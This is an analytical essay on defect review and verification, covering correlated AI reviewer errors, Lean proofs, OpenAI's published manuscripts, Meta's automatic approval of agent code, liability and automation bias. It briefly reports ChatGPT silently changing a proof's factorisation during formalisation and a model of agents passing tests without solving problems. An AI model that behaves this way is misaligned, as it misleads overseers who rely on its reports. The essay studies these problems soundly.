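Two reviewers who each miss 20% of defects will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When their mistakes are correlated, the calculation needs another term. If m is each reviewer's chance of missing a defect and r is the correlation between their misses:

Chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The pair misses 12% of defects, three times as many as independent reviewers would.

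This result could arise if both reviewers are blind to the same 11.1% of defects and each misses a tenth of the others at random. Each then misses 20% in total and both miss 12%, as in the formula. A third reviewer with the same blind spots would reduce the joint figure only to 11.2%, and adding more like it could never bring it below 11.1%. Three independent reviewers who each miss 20% would jointly miss only 0.8%. After two similar reviewers have looked at something, adding a different kind of check is usually better than adding a third similar reviewer.

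John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that even people who work separately make related mistakes. They had programmers at two universities write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million inputs. The programs were individually quite reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

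There is even more reason to expect shared mistakes from AI models, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, chance would produce this a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

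Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, after allowing for differences in accuracy. A model that reviews its own work is the extreme case. The experiments used test questions, so the size of the effect could differ in code review, especially when the reviewer can run the code. Still, they are a good reason not to multiply two miss rates together when an AI model checks a similar model's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) also argue on economic grounds, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, that using AI to verify AI is a tempting shortcut that produces false confidence.

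In the survey Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Human reviewers can lack independence too. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in a public collection had no reviewer except the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones lacked an independent reviewer. That developer may be good at spotting coding errors but is poorly placed to notice mistakes in their own instructions.

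Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists models from Anthropic and OpenAI among the AI reviewers. If the rounds were independent and each had a 20% chance of missing the mistake, all 12 would miss it about four times in a billion. Even if the mistake were difficult enough to raise that chance to 80%, all 12 would miss it only 7% of the time.

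The *Notes* describe another manuscript, which GPT-6 Pro drafted and Codex reviewed (the first is an OpenAI model, the second OpenAI's coding agent). OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the repaired proof. These cases are selected successes, and nobody knows what OSVerify missed in the same papers. But OSVerify also runs on AI models, so the cases suggest that a different way of searching can expose errors that similar models miss when simply asked to review the whole paper.

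### Formal proof

Formal proof avoids the problem of similar judges because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the argument. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules of logic. If the proof contains no unproved placeholders or extra assumptions, and the kernel has no relevant bug, the formal statement is true given the standard axioms. People can therefore have good reason to trust a proof even if an unreliable AI model wrote it.

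Programs can have formal proofs too. CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C with a proof that its output behaves as the original program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs by testing many compilers with random programs. They also found a few in CompCert, but only in parts the proof didn't cover.

The method can take a great deal of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an AI-generated solution to a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because the proof relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had yet formalised.

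A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended requirement. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts a list, but states only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the kernel will accept the proof. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

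Experts make mistakes of this kind quite often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers theorems from 50 papers, which people translated into Lean and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. The audits also found 7 others in which the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, held 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had needed 511 corrections to statements that didn't capture the intended mathematics. The Annals audits are also good evidence for AI reviewers, which did well at a narrow task with a clear text to compare against.

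Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof. OpenAI's August 2026 paper on ten Lean-checked results is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but someone checking the translation into Lean needs to read only the formal statements and the definitions they rely on. These checks don't cover everything a referee does. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which a proof checker can't detect.

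A successful formal check leaves open whether the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that relied on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and its formal proof passed the check even though the original argument was wrong.

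They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says the problem is unlikely to be fatal. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But mathematicians reuse lemmas from papers, and one who cited this lemma would rely on a bound that the Lean code doesn't establish.

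### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that these covered about 42% of the main results by late November, so more than half still depended on ordinary review.

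OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after publication. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction from that manuscript. The company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

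Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found them, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals. If OpenAI's audit found the error within a day, the company could have run that audit before publishing.

The three withdrawals among the 722 manuscripts are a poor guide to how many are wrong, because the number of withdrawals depends on how many people have read the manuscripts closely. Infobae reports that other manuscripts have since needed corrections for faults that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

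The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Suppose, for illustration, that the model claimed to solve all of them and 300 of its proofs were correct. A checker that caught 98% of the 3,700 wrong proofs would still let 74 through, and about a fifth of the published results would be wrong. The real model may have reported failure on most of the problems it couldn't solve, which would make that share much lower. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failed problems too, which would help outsiders estimate the real share.

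Nie and colleagues provide some evidence about similar work. They used OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints on major problems, and it found nontrivial mistakes in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. The main conclusions of all 11 survived revision. The defect rate is therefore 100% if any real mathematical mistake counts as a defect, and 0% if only a false main conclusion does. Even if the 11 were a random sample, finding no false main conclusions among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%.

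A proper estimate would need experts to referee a random sample of the manuscripts without Lean proofs. The closest thing to a systematic reading so far is *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), which examines 38 of the 372 groups for new mathematical ideas and leaves their validity for later study.

Refereeing everything would take far more time. If the 42% figure applies equally to the groups, about 216 of them lack a formal proof. At a guess of 40 hours each, refereeing those would take about 8,600 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. The profession as a whole could manage that, but only a handful of specialists may be able to judge any one result, and they also have other claims to read. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times, the proof is 1,147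 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides whether they believe it.

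## Choosing what a person checks, and who bears the cost

Reviewers who can't examine everything can choose what to check by comparing the cost of each review with the harm it is likely to prevent. The result depends on whose losses they count, because the company that pays for a review is often not the one harmed when a defect gets through.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming objected to depending on inspection, but his rule shows when it pays. Suppose a review costs a company $50 and an escaped defect costs it $2,000. If reviewers catch every defect, reviewing an item costs $50, while releasing it unreviewed costs an average of $2,000 times the defect rate. Review is cheaper when:

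Defect rate > inspection cost ÷ cost of an escaped defect = 50 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5%

The company should inspect every item if the defect rate is above the break-even point, where reviewing an item costs as much as the expected loss from releasing it unreviewed, and inspect none if the rate is below it. Inspecting only some items is never the cheapest choice. At a 2% defect rate, reviewing 1,000 items costs $50,000, releasing them all unreviewed costs $40,000, and reviewing half costs $45,000.

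If reviewers catch only 80% of defects, each review prevents less harm, and the threshold rises to 50 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000), or about 3.1%. If they also flag 5% of sound items, and each false alarm costs $100 to resolve, the threshold rises further, to about 3.4%.

Automated checks change both the defect rate and the threshold above which human review is worth its cost. Suppose 5% of changes are defective, and tests remove half of the defects before a person looks, leaving a rate of about 2.5%. The remaining defects are probably harder to spot, and if reviewers catch only half of them, the threshold rises to 5%. Human review would have been worth its cost before the company added the tests, but now it isn't.

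The rule assumes that the company knows its defect rate, that the rate is steady, and that nothing distinguishes one item from another in advance. If batches vary, a sampling plan can reveal which ones are bad enough to inspect in full. The rule also assumes that there are enough reviewers, and it leaves out the value of what people learn by reviewing.

The cost of an escaped defect is usually the hardest number to estimate. If 999 of every 1,000 escaped defects cost $100 and the other costs $1.9 million, the average is about $2,000. A company that has never had the expensive one will estimate $100. If review costs $50 per item, the company will conclude that review pays only when more than half of its items are defective, even if its reviewers catch every defect.

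### Sorting items by risk

Triage means sorting items by risk so that people first check those where a check prevents the most harm. Suppose the workshop's output triples to 3,000 items a day, 60 of them defective, but the inspector can still examine only 1,000 carefully.

| How the inspector spends the day | Defects caught | Defects escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Skims all 3,000 items, catching 60% of defects | 36 | 24 |
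| Examines a random third carefully, catching 80% | 16 | 44 |
| Examines a third that holds half the defects | 24 | 36 |
| Examines a third that holds 80% of the defects | 38 | 22 |

Checking the chosen third beats skimming only if that third contains more than 75% of the defects. The threshold would be lower if skimming worked less well. If she caught only about 41% of defects by skimming in a third of the usual time, as the search formula used earlier for inspectors predicts, the chosen third would need to contain just over half the defects.

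Triage can make review worthwhile even when the average defect rate is too low to justify it under Deming's rule. The average here is 2%, below the 3.1% threshold, but if a third of the items contain 80% of the defects, that third has a defect rate of 4.8% and the rest has 0.6%. Reviewing the risky third costs $50,000 and prevents about $77,000 of harm. The inspector may also catch more than 80% of the defects there, because people miss a smaller share of defects when defects are more common.

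Defects differ in cost as well as likelihood. A 1% chance of losing customer records worth $500,000 deserves attention before a 20% chance of a misplaced button that costs $100 to fix, since the expected losses are $5,000 and $20.

Many teams start by sorting changes by type. *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) suggests automatically merging routine updates to third-party software components if they pass the tests and security scans. Danjou would spot-check changes that only reorganise code, and save careful review for those that alter behaviour, affect shared parts of the system or would be hard to undo. These categories are sensible, though his company sells tools for merging code and stands to gain from this approach.

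Merging routine updates automatically is less safe when someone is trying to get harmful code through. In 2024, an attacker who had spent years gaining the trust of the XZ Utils project hid a back door in new versions of the widely used compression tool. An engineer discovered it after noticing that remote logins had become slightly slow. Updates like these look routine, so an attacker who knows that a company merges them automatically has good reason to use them.

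Teams don't seem to give risky changes more attention without a deliberate system. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), someone other than the author reviewed 72.2% of human-written changes that affected only an application and 73.4% of those that also altered how it is deployed, although a deployment mistake can take down a whole service. Among contributors without permission to change the project themselves, the odds of human review were 64% lower for AI agents than for people, after adjusting for size and other differences. If people's changes have a 72% chance of review, agents' changes would have about a 49% chance.

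### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta has one of the best-documented systems for automatic approval. Adams and colleagues describe how the system, RADAR, handles most changes written by AI agents:

1. It excludes certain code, such as open-source projects and code subject to financial reporting rules. Each set of standing instructions for an agent also needs a good record, including 60 days without causing a production incident, which is a failure in the live service.
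2. A machine-learning model estimates the risk of the change. Instructions that Meta has specially approved can qualify if the change is among the safest 50%. Others normally have to be among the safest 20%.
3. An AI reviewer reads the change and has to place every part of it in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
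4. An approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then joins the main code.

Human-written changes follow a similar path, but by default they must be among the safest 5%. Meta also caps how many changes agents can merge in a day under each set of instructions, which limits the damage a faulty instruction can do before somebody notices.

Adams and colleagues say the risk model can, for example, catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. A flagged change would then be six times as likely as the average change to cause an incident. If reviewers caught 80% of the faults in the flagged changes, they would prevent 48% of all incidents, which is a strong reason to have them review those changes first.

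RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers reverted its changes a third as often as others, and those changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures are good evidence that the whole system can pick out changes that rarely cause problems. They don't show that RADAR reviews as well as a person, because it accepted only changes that already looked safe. If a risk model put only 2% of incident-causing changes in the half it rated safer, that half would have about a fiftieth of the other half's incident rate even if nobody reviewed either.

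Meta also relaxed the risk limit, making the safest 50% of changes eligible instead of the safest 25%, and the approval rate reached 60%. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not suffer, but they report revert and incident rates only for all RADAR changes combined. The newly eligible changes could be noticeably riskier without visibly changing the combined rates.

The claimed time saving is also unclear. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took about four times as long. They also report a 35% reduction in median review time, which is arithmetically possible.

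Meta could test RADAR properly by having experienced reviewers examine a random tenth of the changes it approves. Their reviews would also give the risk model data on changes that no person would otherwise check.

### Whether a person must review every change

Risk-based approval is a compromise between the Debian and OWASP guidelines, which require human review of every change, and StrongDM's ban on human review. Newman and colleagues quote the ban from the company's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

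The case for mandatory review rests on security and responsibility. An attacker can buy the same AI reviewer that a project uses and rewrite malicious code until the reviewer accepts it, but can't test the code on a particular maintainer beforehand. A maintainer may also ask why a stranger wants the change at all. This protection has limits, since the attacker in the XZ case had become a maintainer.

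StrongDM's ban on human code review makes more sense alongside its testing. By the company's own account, it tests software against descriptions of what users need to do, which it keeps outside the code so that agents can't write code to fit them. It also built imitations of services such as Slack to test against. The ban puts pressure on engineers to improve these tests because they can't rely on a reviewer, but it also removes a chance to catch any requirement the tests omit.

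Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, makes a milder case for abandoning line-by-line review. It argues that an agent can write 500 lines in five seconds, while a person needs half an hour to review them. Its argument is stronger if the person reviews 200 lines an hour, the rate at which engineers in earlier research caught about half of the defects, because the review would then take two and a half hours. Thoughtworks wants people to write tests before the code, limit what agents can do, and discuss difficult designs together. It also wants teams to read some of the agents' code periodically so that they still understand the system.

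Both sides may be right about their own software. Suppose 1% of changes that pass every automated check are still defective, and a reviewer would catch half of those. If each escaped defect costs $2,000, a $50 review prevents an average of $10 of harm. If a defect costs $50,000, perhaps because the code runs on millions of other people's machines, the same review prevents an average of $250 of harm. Debian's operating system is closer to the second case.

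There is little evidence so far on how well AI review replaces human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of agent-written pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Many of the AI comments on the rejected or abandoned pull requests gave developers little to act on. But people may choose to review the changes they find promising, which would produce a gap even if the AI reviews were good.

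An experiment could settle much of the argument about defects. A company would take changes that had passed its automated checks, randomly assign each to human review or direct release, and track outages, security holes and repair costs for a year. To detect a fall in the defect rate from 1% to 0.5%, it would need about 4,700 changes in each group. The company studied by He and colleagues produced around 7,000 pull requests in an average month, so it could collect enough in six weeks. Studying rare disasters would require a much larger trial, or deliberate attempts to get harmful changes past both systems.

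The experiment wouldn't settle the argument about responsibility. A company can hold a named manager responsible for code nobody has read, and some customers may accept that. Others may insist that the responsible person understand what they approved, even if review prevents few defects.

### When skipping review pays

A company that follows Deming's rule will still skip too many reviews if other people bear part of the harm. Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 80% of defects, and each defect that escapes does $2,000 of damage, of which the company bears $400 and its customers bear the rest. Review is then worth its cost to society when the defect rate exceeds 3.1%, but to the company only when it exceeds 15.6%. At a 5% defect rate, a review prevents $80 of harm on average but saves the company only $16, so the company will release the item unreviewed even if it estimates every number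 correctly.

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the AI economy around this problem. It relies on two costs:

Cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automated production but doesn't change the cost of human checking. Experts get faster with experience, but their pay can rise more than their speed. An expert who checks twice as fast but earns three times as much costs 50% more per check. Mistakes also take different amounts of time to show. A compiler catches some errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail, and the person who approved the work remains responsible in the meantime.

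In Catalini and colleagues' model, a company automates a task when that costs less than paying a person, and verifies the result when that costs less than its verification budget. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". Companies release this unverified work anyway because they keep the savings while others bear much of the harm. Each company also has reason to let its competitors develop better checking methods, since everyone benefits from them.

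Science has a similar problem. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author decides once how clearly to set out an argument, but every reader who wants to verify it has to do that checking separately. If five more hours of writing would save 20 readers an hour each, the author still loses those five hours. AI makes papers easier to write without giving authors any more reason to spend the extra time.

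Catalini and colleagues chose their model's equations to represent their argument and did not estimate them from data, so the model shows how companies could end up releasing too much unchecked work, but not how often they do.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a theoretical model of AI agents that divert computing power from useful work to something else, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agents also value their company's profit, so market prices can discourage some of the diversion. If all companies spend more on verification, their agents do more useful work and the companies want more workers, which raises wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable and partly undo the improvement.

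Pinter therefore finds that more verification doesn't necessarily make people better off, although moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can. This finding applies less directly to ordinary mistakes, from which an agent gains nothing.

### Whether checking stays expensive

The prediction of a growing Runaway Risk Zone depends on verification staying expensive while production gets cheaper. Verification stays expensive partly by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count checking as verification only while it needs human judgment. Once a check becomes an automated test, they count it as ordinary production. The remaining verification will always look expensive, so the important question is how much checking still needs human judgment.

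*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), another theoretical paper, distinguishes work that is hard to check only because nobody has built the tools from work that takes an expert to judge even after someone has used it. The first kind should become easier to check as tools improve, as mathematical proofs have with Lean. The second kind probably includes business strategy.

Automated checking isn't always cheap either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improves an AI agent's instructions and tests each improvement on 100 cases. In one run, producing the improvement took about 15,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process), and testing it took about 45 million. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the improvement would cost 1.5 cents and the test $45. But the whole run took only 14 minutes, and this kind of test gets cheaper as computing does.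 The model's formula for human verification doesn't account for that fall in price.

The ratio of checking cost to generation cost is a poor measure of the problem. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a "Verification Tax", which divides the cost of tests, review, security checks and rework by the cost of generating the code. If checking costs $60 and generation falls from $5 to $1, the tax rises from 12 to 60, even though checking still costs $60. A low tax can also mean that a team has skipped its checks. The harm prevented per dollar is more useful for decisions about review.

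The premise therefore seems fairly safe for work whose purpose nobody has fully written down, or whose faults take years to appear, but it is doubtful for work with a precise standard, where checking has already become much easier. Most software falls between the two, and companies can move more of it toward the second kind by writing down what it should do.

### Liability, audits and insurance

A government or customer can make a company check more carefully, without inspecting anything itself, by making the company pay for the defects it releases. In the earlier example, a company that had to pay the full $2,000 for each escaped defect would review items whenever the defect rate exceeded 3.1%, which is also the threshold that is best for society. It could also spend the money on better tests or on preventing defects, if those worked better. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, liability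 works by raising the verification budget.

Strict liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it took too little care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand described negligence in terms close to Deming's rule. He reasoned that an owner is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the severity of that harm.

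The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not a business's lost income. Many software failures will therefore still cost their makers little under the directive.

Liability works only if victims notice the harm, trace it to the defect and can win a claim against a company with enough money to pay. It is reasonable to hope for these conditions when a machine injures someone, but they are much less likely to hold when an AI-written report leads a thousand customers to make slightly worse decisions.

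Random audits with penalties can help with harm that victims don't notice. Suppose an auditor examines 2% of the workshop's released items and catches 80% of the defects among them, so each escaped defect has a 1.6% chance of being found. The workshop ignores $1,600 of the harm from each defect. Fining it $100,000 (1,600 ÷ 0.016) for each defect found would make it account for the full harm. Auditing 60 of the day's 3,000 items costs $3,000, while reviewing them all costs $150,000.

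Such large fines need a very reliable auditor. An auditor who flags 5% of sound items would wrongly fine the workshop about three times a day, so each finding needs a careful second check. A small company may also be unable to pay $100,000, and the auditor would then have to examine more items and charge less for each defect. Some journals and open-source projects charge or ban people who submit bad work, which raises similar problems of proof and fairness.

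Insurance can turn a distant risk of liability into a cost the company pays now. An insurer that charges careless companies more gives them a reason to check, and it may do some of the checking itself. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because an explosion would cost it money. But if the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, insurance can make the problem worse, because a company with full cover and a fixed premium gains little from preventing harm.

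Catalini and colleagues expect AI suppliers to compete by guaranteeing results and paying when their agents fail. They think this could leave the market to a few firms with enough money to cover large losses.

Shared AI models make those losses harder to insure. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, an insurer can plan for about 10 claims. If they all rely on the same model and fail together, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion at once.

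## Approval without examination

Any calculation of when review is worthwhile assumes that reviewers examine the items they approve. But a reviewer can approve an item without looking at it, and the record will be the same. If the workshop's inspector stamps all 1,000 of the day's items without looking, a manager who reads only the log will think the day went well.

### How a check becomes a formality

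Often there isn't enough time to check every item properly, however conscientious the inspector is.

Targets that count completed items penalise an inspector for finding faults. Suppose approving an item takes one minute, while rejecting it takes fifteen because she has to describe the fault, deal with an annoyed colleague and check the repair. She could have approved fifteen items in that time. If a production manager can ship the rejected item anyway, her extra work is wasted, and she will probably stop rejecting items.

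When a machine is nearly always right, a reviewer can slip into approving its work without examining it, even if nobody is pressing her. Suppose an automated check is correct on about 99 of every 100 items, and confirming each answer takes five minutes. She has to work for more than eight hours, on average, to come across one mistake, and she may miss it. If she agrees every time, she is right 99% of the time with no effort, and her accuracy on ordinary items will look almost the same as a careful colleague's.

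Records rarely show whether a reviewer examined a change before approving it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of pull requests received a silent approval, which could come from someone who never opened the change or from someone who read it closely and had nothing to add.

### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists have studied how people rely on machines since well before generative AI. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews experiments on two related problems. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, so that a person misses failures she would have noticed when doing the job by hand. It occurs when other tasks compete for her attention. Automation bias concerns machines that give warnings or advice. A person makes an omission error when she overlooks a problem because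 the machine didn't flag it, and a commission error when she follows the machine's wrong advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in a 1999 experiment. They had 80 students do a simulated flight task that included watching several gauges, which showed correct information throughout. Half the students had an aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. On six occasions the aid gave no warning of a real event. Students without the aid caught 97% of those events, while students with it caught 59%. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time.

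In a second study, Skitka's team taught some people about automation bias beforehand, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Letting trainees experience failures seems to work better than warning them. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, people whose diagnostic aid had made mistakes during practice later checked more of the underlying data than people who had only been told that it could be wrong, but still not everything they needed to. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts show automation bias too, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

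In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did two tasks by hand while a machine handled a third. They caught 82% of the machine's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. A reviewer may therefore check an AI system less carefully when its error rate is steady than when it clearly varies.

Automation bias can look like other problems that need different remedies. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes reviewers who defer to a machine from those who haven't followed the situation and those whose skill has declined. A reviewer who defers may be able to find the fault if asked to look for it.

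### Experiments with AI advice

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors defer to AI in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw the original recommendations.

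This is good evidence that a course doesn't make people immune, although the trial was small and can't show how much worse the doctors would have done without the course. An error rate of one in two is also much higher than doctors normally encounter. That rate could have made them suspicious, in which case they would defer more to a system that is usually right.

In another 2025 experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI-generated annotations. When participants had to correct each annotation they marked as wrong, they accepted more wrong annotations. Paying them for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but this was a correlation, so making people more sceptical might not have the same effect. The finding about corrections is more useful, because an employer can control how much extra work a rejection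 creates. Most review systems make approval a single click and require an explanation for anything else.

### Boeing's missing record

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet, causing minor injuries to eight people. The panel was a door plug, which fills a fuselage opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that the four bolts meant to hold the plug down had been missing since before delivery.

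The bolts were in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle. In September 2023 Boeing staff opened the plug so that a contractor could replace faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and called for an inspection afterwards, but nobody created one. Someone closed the plug without the bolts on the evening of 19 September, when no members of the door team were on duty. A photograph that employees texted each other that evening, while discussing the cabin interior, shows three of the bolt positions empty.

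The next day a quality inspector gave the final signoff that the area was ready for insulation. She had verified that every recorded step of the rivet repair had a signature, but she told investigators that the signoff hadn't involved looking at the airplane. Panels already covered the plug by then, and the records she checked didn't show that anyone had opened it. Her check could catch an unfinished task only if the task had been recorded.

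Boeing had earlier tried to rely less on separate inspectors. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the company planned to cut about 900 of roughly 3,000 inspection jobs in the area over two years, partly by having mechanics verify more of their own work. Boeing later restored some of the inspections, and after the accident it said it had 20% more inspectors than in 2019. The cuts may have weakened quality control in general, but the NTSB did not name them as a cause of this accident. More inspectors would probably not have helped, because inspection of the plug depended on the removal record.

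High volume is also a weak explanation, because Boeing was building 30 to 38 of these airplanes a month, compared with about 52 before 2018. But output had fallen below 10 during the pandemic, and Boeing raised it again by hiring many people who had never worked in manufacturing. A manager told investigators that the share of workers with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25% and 30%. The only door team member with real experience of opening these plugs was on leave on both days.

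Flying's *NTSB Grills Boeing Over Max 9 Door Plug Loss* describes testimony that production goals made people work so fast that they often made mistakes. Several production workers also mentioned pressure to the NTSB, though most did not consider it undue.

Managers' decisions left new workers heavily dependent on paperwork. Managers did not assess the risk of increasing production with a less experienced workforce, and the door team trained on the job with no task list or record of who had learned what. The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases where it applied. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years and repeatedly reminded employees about it. The Federal Aviation Administration accepted each of these corrections. In the year before the plug was opened, its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton but linked none of them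 to the removals instruction.

After the accident, Boeing and its supplier designed devices that would hold the plug even without its bolts. Workers would not be able to fit the cabin wall panels until the devices were engaged. Like Shingo's dish for the switch springs, this would reveal an omission even if nobody had recorded the work.

### Foreclosure affidavits

In roughly half of US states, a lender normally has to go to court to foreclose on a home. In a routine case, it can file an affidavit instead of calling a witness. An employee swears in the affidavit, from personal knowledge, that the borrower has defaulted and owes a particular sum. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 affidavits and other documents a month. If he worked 21 eight-hour days and did nothing else, he had about one minute for each.

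Stephan admitted in a Maine case that he didn't read the affidavits in full or sign them in front of the notary who certified his oath. In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), the state's highest court called his affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice". Federal bank regulators examined 14 companies that collected mortgage payments and found that signers elsewhere also often failed to check the documents.

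The companies didn't have enough trained staff for the number of foreclosures. According to the regulators' *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), about 2.4 million American mortgages were in foreclosure at the end of 2010. But the companies could have hired more people or filed cases more slowly. GMAC had also been warned before foreclosures peaked. The trial judge in Maine noted that a Florida court had sanctioned the company over similar affidavits in 2006.

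The practice of signing affidavits without checking them may have lasted so long because most of their basic claims were true. The regulators found that the borrowers in their sample were seriously behind on their payments, so a careful signer would usually have signed anyway. But they did not fully reconstruct each borrower's payments, and their sample can't rule out the wrong amounts or wrongful foreclosures that courts rely on affidavits to catch.

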